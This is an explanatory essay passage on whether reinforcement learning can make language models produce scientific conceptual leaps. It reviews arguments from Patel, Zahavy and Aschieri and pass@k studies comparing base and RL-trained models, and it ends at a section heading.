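A reward for accuracy would have become a worse guide to William Prout's hypothesis as the data improved. Prout proposed in 1815 that the atomic weights of the elements are whole numbers. Most seemed close, but chlorine came out at 35.5. His followers blamed impurities, and when no chemical reaction removed them, they suggested that weights might come in simple fractions. More precise measurements then gave 35.46, which is 0.04 away from the nearest half, so the reward would have counted more strongly against his hypothesis.

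About a century after Prout's proposal, scientists discovered that chlorine is a mixture of two isotopes, kinds of atom that behave almost identically in chemical reactions. About three quarters of the atoms have a weight near 35 and the rest near 37, which gives an average of about 35.5. Prout's whole numbers were nearly right for the separate isotopes.

Patel concludes that nobody can easily train a model by RL to make big conceptual breakthroughs. He also thinks that a society of AI scientists would need individuals who pursue their own hunches unreasonably for decades, as Prout's followers did. That is a fair lesson from Prout, but the astronomers who looked for Vulcan were also stubborn, and they were wrong. Preserving good ideas through stubbornness therefore also requires supporting work on many bad ones.

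The argument doesn't cover every conceptual leap. Patel contrasts Newton, who could check his law of gravity against the Moon's orbit, with Darwin, whose evidence was circumstantial and built up slowly. Natural selection seems the simpler idea, yet Darwin published it 172 years after Newton's *Principia*. Patel suggests that the lack of a decisive test may be one reason, and that Darwin also needed geologists to establish that the Earth was old enough. But if Newton's law could be checked quickly, a grader could have rewarded at least one major leap soon after someone wrote it down.

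### Learned judgement as a substitute for confirmation

Scientists often recognise a promising theory long before anyone confirms it. An optimist can propose training a model to make the same judgement and using its scores as the reward. AlphaZero's value estimate is a precedent, because nobody had to write down what makes a position good. Patel points out that nobody can articulate scientists' rules of thumb, but a model might learn them from examples.

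There are few conceptual leaps to train on. AlphaZero learned from millions of finished games, whereas the history of science contains perhaps a few dozen leaps on the scale of Copernicus's. Language models' training data also includes how each of those leaps turned out, so a model that favors Copernicus's theory over Ptolemy's may only be reproducing a memorized answer.

A reader commenting on Dwarkesh Patel's essay argues that the lack of a fixed objective is a bigger problem than the delay. Researchers argue about what the reward should be, and in the commenter's words, "RL needs a fixed objective; science is the discipline of editing the objective." Copernicus cared about uniform circular motion, while Newton wanted one law for falling bodies and planets. A judge trained on the astronomy of 1543 would have learned what astronomers wanted then. This seems to me the most serious objection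 to learned judgement, because more examples from the same period would not fix the problem.

Other commenters on Patel's essay think he overstates his case. One points out that much valuable science is in biology, where experiments can be fairly fast. The same reader adds that neural networks, the technology behind language models, were unpopular for years because rival methods gave better results. That changed when a few stubborn researchers showed what much larger networks could do. A grader that compared methods on the benchmarks of the time would have discouraged the work that led to today's AI.

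### Deduction, induction and abduction

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, is concerned with how scientists get new theories to grade. He uses three terms from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce:

- Deduction applies a rule to a case and obtains a result. From Newton's laws and the positions of the known planets, an astronomer calculates where Uranus should be. If the premises are true, so is the conclusion.
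- Induction infers a rule from many cases and their results. A physicist drops many objects and concludes that all bodies fall with the same acceleration.
- Abduction starts from a rule and a surprising result, and proposes a case, or a new rule, that would explain the surprise. Le Verrier knew Newton's laws, saw that Uranus was off course, and proposed an unseen planet.

Zahavy argues that language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abductive jump that science requires.

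Zahavy can't mean all abduction, because programs already suggest explanations for surprising facts. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he accepts that models can choose the most plausible of several known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease, but denies that they can invent an explanation that nobody has yet put into words, which he calls manipulative abduction. By his distinction, curved spacetime required manipulative abduction, but Le Verrier's new planet did not, because it was a familiar kind of explanation.

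### The case of general relativity

Zahavy asks whether an AI with the knowledge available to Einstein could have invented general relativity. Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity covered only observers moving at constant velocity. He wanted a theory that also covered acceleration, and looking for one led him to a new account of gravity.

The data gave Einstein little reason to look for a new theory of gravity. Newton's theory relies on a body's resistance to acceleration being equal to its response to gravity, and experiments had by then confirmed this to about one part in a billion. The only known anomaly was Mercury's orbit.

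Zahavy's point is that a system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost nothing to learn from. Suppose that a theory with adjustable numbers $\theta$ predicts the value $p_\theta$ and the measured value is $m$. A common measure of error is $L = (p_\theta - m)^2$, and training adjusts $\theta$ according to the gradient

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta} = 2\,(p_\theta - m)\,\frac{dp_\theta}{d\theta}.$$

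When prediction and measurement nearly agree, the gradient is close to zero and training barely changes the theory. Rewarding simplicity might not help either. Zahavy thinks a system rewarded this way would have added a planet before it tried curved geometry, because curved geometry complicated the theory before it simplified anything.

A conflict between concepts motivated Einstein. In Newton's theory, gravity acts across empty space, while in James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, forces travel through fields. Einstein found this division unacceptable and wanted a field theory of gravity.

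The decisive idea came in 1907, when Einstein realised that a person falling freely from a roof would feel no gravity. Conversely, if a physicist in a sealed lift accelerating upwards in deep space let go of some objects, they would all seem to fall at the same rate, just as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that the two situations are physically the same, which is now known as the equivalence principle. By 1912 he had inferred from it that gravity bends light and slows clocks.

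He then worked with the mathematician Marcel Grossmann to find the equations. By 1913 they had identified the right way to measure the curvature of spacetime and had written down equations very close to the final ones. The new theory had to reproduce Newton's law where gravity is weak and unchanging, and Grossmann concluded that their candidate failed this test. The mistake was in their assumption about what a weak, unchanging gravitational field looks like, but they abandoned the candidate and published complicated equations that turned out to be wrong.

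Einstein spent two years defending the wrong theory. In November 1915 he returned to the earlier approach, and by the end of the month he had the field equations

$$R_{ik} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,g_{ik}R = -\kappa\,T_{ik}.$$

The left side describes the curvature of spacetime, and the right side describes the matter and energy that produce it.

Zahavy thinks current models could do much of this work but could not propose the equivalence principle. In his view, a modern language model could plausibly derive the equations from the assumptions Einstein had in 1915 and then calculate Mercury's orbit. It could also drop assumptions one at a time until it found the one that caused the 1913 mistake. It might even notice for itself that Maxwell's constant speed of light is incompatible with Newton's absolute time, much as a program finds a bug in code.

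The mistake of 1913 also bears on Patel's argument, because a grader that shared Grossmann's assumption would have rejected a nearly correct theory and rewarded a wrong one. Two years later, though, the revised theory could be tested quickly once it was proposed, because the data already existed. Einstein announced on 18 November 1915 that his revised equations gave the right orbit for Mercury, a week before he presented their final form and years before Arthur Eddington measured the bending of starlight.

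### Simulated worlds

Zahavy compares Einstein's imagined lift to the practice problems that AlphaProof generated for itself. Both involve inventing a variation and working out what follows. But AlphaProof's variations all obey the fixed rules of mathematics, while Einstein used his to arrive at a new rule. Zahavy thinks Einstein could do this because he knew what weight and acceleration feel like, which a language model has only in words.

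Zahavy therefore looks to world models, systems that simulate physical surroundings. He doesn't think a video generator such as Google's Veo is enough, since it may show an apple falling only because apples fall in its training videos. Google's Genie lets a user act inside the simulated scene. Zahavy hopes a later system like it, with consistent physics, would let an AI cut the lift's cable and see what happens.

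Even a perfect simulator might not supply the missing idea. Newton's mechanics already predicts that objects in an accelerating lift will seem to fall together, so the AI could have calculated anything the simulation showed it. Einstein's leap was to treat a familiar coincidence as a law of nature. Zahavy doesn't explain how a simulator would prompt an AI to do that, and he reports no experiment in which one did.

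Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is also pursuing world models. He left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build them. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026), he argues that language models do well at tasks such as coding but are built around language, while data from cameras and other sensors are messier and harder to predict. He wants systems that can anticipate the results of their own actions. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he explained why he considers language models a dead end. In June, he had allowed that better ones could be a path, if "kind of a slow way". His objection concerns human-level intelligence in general, and a system could fall well short of that and still have a great scientific idea.

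### Leaps without a body

The general relativity case suggests a reply to Zahavy. Prediction errors were tiny, but the contradiction between theories was clear, and Zahavy accepts that an AI might find it. Reinforcement learning can use any score, not only prediction error. A grader could reward theories of gravity for removing the contradiction while reproducing Newton's law in weak fields.

The wrong theory of 1913 might have passed both of those tests, but it failed a third because it gave the wrong orbit for Mercury. A grader that applied all three would have rejected it and accepted the theory of 1915, so reinforcement learning could have had a usable reward for this leap. But someone would first have had to decide that Mercury's orbit was a test of gravity rather than a clue to a missing planet.

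Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, argue from Max Planck's example that a conceptual leap needs no bodily experience. In 1900 Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with light in separate packets. He didn't get there by imagining a sensation, and he already had a formula that fitted the measurements. Balani and Panda still side with the sceptics, because they think a system abandons a rule only when its errors have physical consequences for it, as they never do for today's language models. But training already penalises wrong answers, and it's unclear why the penalty would have to be physical.

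Balani and Panda also relay a reply by a critic named Zheng-Xin, who points out that general relativity can be reached by a second route. Richard Feynman started from special relativity and quantum field theory, supposed that a particle called the graviton carries gravity, and reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction. The theory can therefore be derived without imagining a falling lift, but this doesn't show that an AI could have derived it in 1907, because quantum field theory didn't yet exist.

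*Abduction Without a Body?* (Farmer, 2026) offers a more direct challenge, describing a leap that Farmer says a model made. The model, which could read images, received a figure about the lasting effects of gravitational waves. It proposed that the mathematics was equivalent to a method astronomers use to map unseen mass from distorted images of galaxies, and then verified the claim. Farmer calls this identity abduction, the discovery that two separately developed structures are the same. He thinks a good diagram can make such a match visible to a system without a body.

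Farmer offers one episode as a counterexample to the claim that models can never do this, and says it isn't evidence of general scientific creativity. The leap is also modest on this report's scale, since both structures already existed. Balani and Panda suggest that the equivalence principle might be an identity abduction too, because it is the claim that two kinds of mass are one. If so, Farmer's example is closer to Einstein's than it looks, though Einstein also had to see that the identity required a new theory of gravity.

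Farmer has another argument that doesn't depend on the episode. Zahavy may mean only that people with bodies had to create the concepts first. If so, language models already have what they need, because they learn from what those people wrote and drew.

*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) tries to make conceptual leaps measurable by dividing them into four steps: finding the default explanation of some data, abandoning it when constraints rule it out, checking the replacement against new evidence, and building further leaps on top. The experiments test the second step with small abstract puzzles. In the simplest, one starting item leads through a hidden stage to one final item, and the obvious guess is that the hidden stage also contains one item. The puzzle then adds an operation on the hidden stage that must move something, must undo itself when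 repeated, and must leave in place the item that the starting item leads to. If the hidden stage can contain at most three items, the only solution has one item that stays put and two that swap places.

On one family of these puzzles, three of the 14 models gave the obvious answer in 106 of 108 trials without the constraints, and the correct unusual answer in 159 of 162 trials with them. So these models can construct an answer other than their default. But the puzzles supply both the constraints and the form of the answer, which Einstein had to find himself. Shi and colleagues say they have not tested whether models can find these.

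These replies all appeared in August 2026. *The Socratic PAUSE* (November 2026) describes Zahavy's limit as still debated, because laboratory experiments have confirmed some predictions from hypotheses proposed by AI systems such as Google's Co-Scientist. Those confirmations are evidence against the claim that models can't do abduction at all, but they are weaker evidence against Zahavy's limit if the hypotheses combine known kinds of explanation.

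### Concepts that pay off later

Zahavy wrote mainly about physics. The mathematician Federico Aschieri makes a similar distinction within mathematics, where the evidence has changed fastest. His *Mechanical Intelligence and Creative Intelligence*, a May 2026 response to the AI refutation of Erdős's conjecture, defines mechanical intelligence as the ability to acquire existing concepts efficiently and creative intelligence as the ability to invent new ones. He considers the refutation impressive but mechanical, because the AI combined known techniques.

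He also cited the models' "catastrophic failure" on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a player has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. That evidence is now out of date. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score was about 0.5 percent when the test came out in March 2026, but GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent in September with the foundation's standard setup.

By the end of July, AI systems had settled two more well-known conjectures. In *What Is Creativity?*, Aschieri admitted that "mechanical" now sounded dismissive and renamed the two kinds of intelligence analytic and synthetic. He kept the distinction, arguing that none of the three results had produced a new general technique. The September result on fluid motion doesn't clearly break this pattern, since Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster credits its key ideas to two human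 mathematicians.

Aschieri also explains why reinforcement learning might favour one kind of intelligence over the other. In Aschieri's example, a model that spends 10,000 steps inventing a new mathematical language gets no credit, because it has solved no part of the problem it was given. This is slightly too strong, because a new concept does get credit if it helps to solve the problem within the same attempt. But a concept that would have helped only with other problems, years later, gets none, and many of the best mathematical concepts are of that kind.

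His history of linear algebra supports both sides. Gottfried Leibniz and Gabriel Cramer arranged the coefficients of equations in grids to help solve them. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians began to treat a whole grid, or matrix, as a single object that they could multiply. The path from the first grids to the modern definition of a vector space, which Giuseppe Peano gave in 1888, took about two centuries and didn't depend on any single Einstein. An optimist can say that a grader could have rewarded many of the small steps, because they made equations easier to solve. But Hermann Grassmann had published much of the final theory in 1844, and other mathematicians ignored it for decades.

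Aschieri raises the best objection to his own view. Doctoral students also train on problems set by others, and many have their first deep ideas only when they get years to work on one question. Models that run for weeks or months might develop the same way, although he thinks their limited memory may hold them back. He expects to know by the end of 2027. If models routinely solve very hard problems by then but still create no important concepts, he will conclude that they have reached a fundamental limit.

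### Leaps as a response to limited computing power

In another comment on Patel's essay, a reader questions whether a machine would need to make the historical leaps. On this view, Copernicus rearranged the problem so that Kepler and Newton, with their limited human brains, could find the laws. An AI with far more computing power might go directly from the observations to Newton's laws. The historical breakthroughs would then partly reflect how little humans could calculate. *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (Asvin G., 2025) similarly suggests that humans and machines may develop different styles of mathematics because they face different computational trade-offs.

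A rough calculation shows both the appeal of this idea and its difficulty. The right-hand side of Newton's law of gravitation,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

takes about nine symbols to write, if one counts the multiplication, division and power signs. With 20 symbols to choose from, there are about 5 × 10¹¹ strings of that length, and a computer could try them all. But the 20 symbols already include mass, and no table of planetary positions has a column for mass. Someone, or some program, has to introduce the concept before the search can use it.

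The commenter also assumes that the machine has "the right selection criteria" for choosing among descriptions of the world. Those criteria would serve the same purpose as the reward that Patel says nobody knows how to write, so extra computing power alone doesn't resolve his objection. It does weaken Zahavy's argument, because a machine that reached a new theory by brute calculation would not need Einstein's imagined lift.

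## Whether reinforcement learning finds solutions the base model could not

The optimists' argument depends on reinforcement learning giving a model new abilities. If training only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, practice on graded problems might make it excellent at exams without leading to any discoveries. Researchers can test this by giving the same problems to a base model and a copy trained with reinforcement learning, then checking whether the copy solves any that the base model can't.

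A language model normally gives every token some probability, however small, so it could in principle produce any finite text, including a proof of any provable theorem. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that training can make such a text much more likely without changing whether it was possible. The practical question is whether training makes a solution likely enough to find in a feasible number of attempts.

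### Pass@k

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, this equals $1-(1-p)^k$. Researchers don't know $p$, so they make $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and use the estimate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of possible selections of $k$ attempts that contain only failures. With ten attempts, two of them correct, and $k=3$, 56 of the 120 possible selections contain only failures, so the estimate is $1 - 56/120$, or about 53 percent. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

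Training can raise this average at small $k$ and lower it at large $k$. Suppose a base model has a 10 percent chance on each of two problems, and training raises the first chance to 90 percent but cuts the second to 0.1 percent. Pass@1 rises from 10 to 45 percent. But with 100 attempts, the base model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model has only about a 10 percent chance of solving the second, so its pass@100 is about 55 percent. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, think this kind of polarisation explains the results that started the debate.

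### Groups in which every attempt fails

GRPO, the training method described earlier, scores each attempt against its group's average, so when every attempt fails, all the advantages are 0 and the rewards don't change the model. This is one reason to expect training to stay close to what the base model already does. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that, as a result, a model is least likely to learn anything from the problems it most needs to learn from.

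If a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 64 attempts will contain a success only 0.6 percent of the time. Training would need about 157 groups, on average, to get one it could learn from. Running the base model 10,000 times would produce at least one solution 63 percent of the time. A large search can therefore solve problems that training rarely learns from.

GRPO weights a rare success heavily when one occurs. In a group of 64 attempts with one success, the success gets an advantage of about 7.9 and each failure about −0.13. So a model can learn a solution that appears once in 10,000 attempts, given enough training. If the solution appeared once in a billion attempts, the first success would take about 16 million groups.

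### Base models that catch up

In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University published *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the comparison that most later studies address. They tested open base models against versions trained with RLVR. For mathematics, they used three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The six problem sets ranged from school arithmetic to competition mathematics.

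The trained models did better when $k$ was small. As $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every set. On Minerva, a set with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more problems than its trained version at $k=128$. Some trained models lost an initial lead of nearly 30 percent. Yue and colleagues also found that pass@1 rose during training while pass@256 fell. They concluded that the base models could already reach the trained models' solutions, and that training had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

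They limited their claim to "current" methods. They suggested that training on a larger scale, or on tasks where the model acts and gets responses over many turns, might do better.

An average score doesn't show which problems a model became able to solve and which it could no longer solve, so Wu and colleagues counted both. They first reported this work in July 2025, but the counts below come from an October 2026 revision. They gave each model 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and between 1,024 and 16,384 at each of the other problems, which included logic puzzles, programming and factual questions.

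| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2, 1.5 billion | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. Some of these changes are due to luck. A problem that a model solves on average once in 8,192 attempts has a 37 percent chance of going unsolved in a run of that length, so it can look gained or lost even when the model's ability to solve it has not changed. But luck alone should produce about as many gains as losses.

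Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on a single attempt much more than it changed the share of puzzles solved within many attempts. On one set of graph-colouring puzzles, the first version of ProRL answered 96 percent correctly in a single attempt, against 12 percent for the model it started from. With 2,048 attempts, both reached 100 percent. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28 percent with one attempt and the starting model 4 percent, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30 percent and the starting model 40 percent. ProRL kept its lead at the highest number of attempts tested on three other kinds of puzzle, including a larger version of graph colouring.

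ProRL began with a small model that had already learned from worked solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The small model was therefore not a true base model, and it may have inherited some of the benefits that the comparison was meant to measure.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Most of these mathematics tests check only the final answer, and a model can reach a right answer by bad reasoning. This risk grows with the number of attempts. Several of the studies use the AIME, an American school competition whose answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random would have a 64 percent chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts.

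Wen, Liu and colleagues made this objection in June 2025 in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, calling pass@k "a flawed measure of reasoning". They proposed a stricter version that counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. The estimator is the same, except that $c$ is the number of attempts that pass both tests.

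They applied the stricter measure to Qwen2.5-32B and a version of it trained on 17,000 mathematics problems. They used another language model to check the reasoning in each attempt several times, and read some of the doubtful cases themselves. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one, as Yue and colleagues had found. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams at every $k$ up to 1,024. The difference was small on two easier problem sets, and there was no improvement on Minerva. The training problems all had whole-number answers, which may have been poor preparation for Minerva's physics problems.

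Yue and colleagues expected this objection and read some of the reasoning themselves. Among the hardest AIME 2024 problems that each model answered correctly, the base model had at least one sound solution to five of six, and the trained model to four of six. They left out one unclear case for the base model. This is evidence that the base model was not merely guessing, but it covers only a handful of problems. Wen and colleagues covered more attempts but relied on a judge that can make mistakes, which they acknowledge as a key limitation. A year of the AIME has only 30 problems, so a few disputed solutions could change either result.

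Programming gives a cleaner test, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. In the 2026 version of their paper, Wen and colleagues accept ordinary pass@k for code and report that the 7-billion-parameter AceReason-Nemotron beat its starting model on most editions of LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems, even at large $k$. In Wu and colleagues' count, the same model gained 23 problems and lost 47 across all tasks outside mathematics. Both results could be right if training expanded the range of problems the model could solve in programming contests and narrowed it elsewhere.

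Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding correct answers can teach sound reasoning, even though the grader never checks the reasoning. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that faulty reasoning does. If $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, sound attempts have a positive advantage on average and faulty ones a negative one, so GRPO tends to make sound reasoning more likely. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.9, $\beta$ is 0.2, and the model reasons soundly 30 percent of the time. The average reward is then 0.41, and the average advantage is about +1.0 for sound attempts and −0.4 for faulty ones.

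This kind of learning stops when the model gets every answer in a group right, because the advantages are then all zero, as they are when every answer is wrong. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to answer most of the training questions correctly almost every time. Yet on a typical question of this kind, only about 70 percent of its right answers rested on sound reasoning. A reward for the answer alone could not correct the reasoning behind the rest, but Lean would avoid this problem because it checks every step of a proof.

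### Longer training and outside help

If failed groups are the obstacle, more training might overcome it, because rare solutions would have more chances to appear. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argued in October 2025 that a model's reach may first shrink and later grow. They derived the average change that one update makes to the raw score $z_v$ of a token $v$:

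$$\mathbb{E}(\Delta z_v) = \eta\,\pi(v)\Big[(1-\pi(v))\hat{A}(v) - \sum_{u \neq v}\pi(u)\hat{A}(u)\Big].$$

Here $\pi(v)$ is the token's current probability, $\hat{A}(v)$ is its advantage, and $\eta$ sets the size of the update. If the advantages measure how far each token's reward lies from the policy's average, the bracket reduces to $\hat{A}(v)$. The change is then proportional to the token's probability times its advantage, so the update barely affects a token that the model rarely chooses, even if its advantage is large.

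The same formula applies to whole approaches to a problem. Suppose a model has three approaches. It uses the first 50 percent of the time, and that one works in 60 percent of cases. The second always works, but the model tries it only 1 percent of the time. The third never works, and the model uses it the remaining 49 percent of the time. At this stage, the first approach's score rises about 21 times as fast as the second's. Later in training, the model uses the first approach 98 percent of the time and the third 1 percent. If it still uses the second 1 percent of the time, the second's score now rises about twice as fast as the first's, because the first approach's success rate is now barely above the average.

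Yao and colleagues call these two stages exploitation and exploration. On their account, training narrows the model at first and may broaden it later, so the result a researcher sees depends on when training stops. However, the better approach must remain probable enough after the first stage to be sampled again, and it must earn more reward than the approach the model already uses most. If both always worked, the rewards would not make the rarer one more likely.

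Their experiments don't follow the second stage directly. They tested a variant of GRPO that learns only from below-average attempts, making failures less likely without reinforcing any particular success. This preserves more of the model's variety. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 7,500 problems. On AIME 2025, the base model and the version trained with ordinary GRPO both had a pass@256 of 46.7 percent, while the new variant reached 66.7 percent, a gain of six problems out of 30. Some of those answers could be lucky guesses, which the test counts as correct.

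Wu and colleagues' results are hard to fit into this account. ProRL is designed for prolonged training and includes several measures to keep the model exploring, but it still lost more than three problems for every one it gained. When Wu and colleagues tracked the range of problems a model could solve during training, that range grew on AIME 2025 and Minerva at intermediate stages but ended smaller than it started. Yao and colleagues describe the opposite order. Longer training may be necessary for a model to solve new problems, but it doesn't seem to be enough.

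Another way around failed groups is to show the model worked solutions. Cai and colleagues first give the model 256 attempts at each training problem and note when the first correct answer appears. They pick ten problems that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it doesn't solve in 256, choosing those closest to the two limits. A teacher model writes solutions to these twenty problems, and the researchers train the model on them. They then apply ordinary GRPO, using problems that suit the model's new level, and repeat the whole procedure until they have run it three times.

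Across five starting models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this approach raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points on two years of AIME problems and an easier set. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The improvement can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone, because the teacher supplied methods the models lacked. Yue and colleagues had already found that a model can learn new ways of reasoning from a stronger model's solutions.

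It took strikingly little help, but nobody can write a worked solution to an unsolved problem. AlphaProof's practice on variants of a hard problem may be a better model for research, because easier variants also give the training program some successes to learn from and don't require anyone to know the answer already.

### Combining simpler skills

A model can also learn to solve a problem without ever succeeding at it during training. Suppose the problem takes two steps, and the model gets each one right 1 percent of the time. It gets both right once in 10,000 attempts, so a group of 64 attempts at the whole problem will almost always contain no success. Practice on either step alone is much more productive, because 47 percent of groups contain a success. If this practice raises the model's success rate on each step to 90 percent, it will solve the whole problem 81 percent of the time.

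Wang and colleagues tested this idea in February 2026. They invented four systems of symbols, each with its own rules for combining two items, so that the models could not have memorised the answers. In one system, the items are groups of three letters, and the model combines two groups by adding the alphabet positions of their corresponding letters, counting A as 0 and wrapping around after Z. Combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. The researchers trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on 12,800 problems that each required a single combination, then tested them on 800 problems that required two to five combinations in a row.

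Before training, the models failed many test problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they could solve 22.6 percent of these problems at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on the ones they could solve was about 60 percent. Multiplying the success rates of the separate steps predicted success on the whole problem fairly well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

Wang and colleagues regard this as a new capability, while Yue and colleagues might call it better use of an existing one. A model that gets each step right 30 percent of the time will complete a five-step problem about once in 400 attempts, and has a 73 percent chance of failing 128 times in a row. The base model could therefore probably have solved some of the "unsolvable" problems in a few thousand attempts, and in that sense it already had the capability.

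The distinction matters less as the chain gets longer. A model that gets each step right 30 percent of the time completes 20 steps about once in 29 billion attempts. At 70 percent, it succeeds about once in 1,250. The same effect made small gains in judgement valuable in the 20-step search described earlier, and in this case experiments on short chains provide evidence that reinforcement learning can produce it. This is the best reason to think that training could bring hard research problems within reach even if it never teaches a model a new step.

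Training weakened some skills here too. It rewards the average result, so one skill can decline as others improve. The Llama and Gemma models got worse at some combinations they had already mastered, though the Qwen models mostly did not.

The experiment also favoured the idea because Wang and colleagues knew which steps the test problems would need and gave the models practice on each kind. Someone working on an open problem often doesn't know what the steps are. If one of them is an idea that the model almost never has, that step remains the obstacle even if the model gets better at the others.

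### A few decisions in each solution

The comparisons so far treat each attempt as a whole. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues looked for the particular choices that make a trained model better. They used a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion parameters, a version of it trained with GRPO, and the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Training had raised pass@1 from 10.0 to 19.3 percent.

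They ran both models together on each solution and compared the models' most likely tokens at every position. Where these matched, the base model wrote the next token as usual. Where they differed, the trained model supplied it. The trained model supplied only about 4 percent of the tokens, but pass@1 rose to 18.4 percent, an increase equal to 90.5 percent of the gain from training.

The trained model nearly always began with one of these tokens, the word "Alright", and simply making the base model start with it recovered 35 percent of the gain. The word probably leads the base model into a style of careful reasoning that it had already learned from its training text, since one opening word can hardly supply mathematical insight.

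The later choices contributed more and were harder to imitate. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule cut the base model's pass@1 to 4.5 percent. Using the base model's most probable token wherever the two models disagreed gave 14.7 percent, well below the combined system's score. Most of the changes in successful solutions were ordinary rewordings, so the researchers could not list the ideas that training had added. They suggest that training may have improved the model's ability to recognise when its reasoning has gone wrong.

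Training changed which step the model was likely to take next at a few points, and those changes redirected the rest of the solution. This is close to what the optimists mean by intuition. The base model still generated about 96 percent of the text, which supports the view that it already had most of the necessary knowledge.

A larger run shows the effect of the number of attempts. The figures are percentages of the 120 problems.

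| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |

The base model catches up with the trained one at 256 attempts, much as it did in 2025. But the combined system does better than the trained model at that point, so the trained model's choices were still useful even where its own range of solutions had become too narrow. The combined system's lead over the base model is less certain, because the margin of error includes zero. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish that training created any line of reasoning unavailable to the base model. The combined system also runs both models at every step, so it uses more computation for the same number of attempts.

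### How many attempts are worth counting

Yue and colleagues acknowledge that if $k$, the number of attempts, is astronomically large, a program choosing tokens at random would eventually write a correct solution. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, it would produce a particular 500-token proof about once in $10^{2500}$ attempts. That would not mean the program already knew the proof. Yue and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing models only at practical numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. If a base model needed a trillion attempts to solve a problem and a trained model needed a thousand, the solution would technically be "already in" the base model, but only the trained model would be useful for finding it.

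The number of attempts that is practical depends on the grader as well as the computer. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, which makes sense only if a grader such as Lean can pick out the success. A mathematician with Lean and a large computing budget should therefore worry if training lowers pass@1,000. For a chemist who can test only five compounds, the relevant measure is pass@5. The trained models were clearly better in that range, so the narrowing that Wu and colleagues measured would matter little to the chemist. It is most damaging in mathematics, where companies can run very large searches, though they can also run the base model or earlier versions of the trained one on the same problem.

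None of these results can be applied directly to the systems behind the mathematical proofs of 2026. The models studied had between 1 and 32 billion adjustable numbers, most of the training used short problems with known answers, and the largest AI companies don't publish the details of their own training. In Wu and colleagues' count, larger models lost fewer problems but also gained fewer, partly because they had fewer left to gain. Neither decline can be assumed to continue up to the largest systems.

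The studies give the optimists a plausible account of how reinforcement learning could reach solutions that use known methods, or new methods made of familiar steps. Training makes each step more reliable, and the improvements multiply. The studies also make the sceptics' claim about conceptual leaps more precise. If a leap depends on one idea that the base model almost never produces, training can't reinforce that idea until it appears in some attempt, and the grader must then score that attempt above the others.

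## What the mathematical proofs of 2026 show

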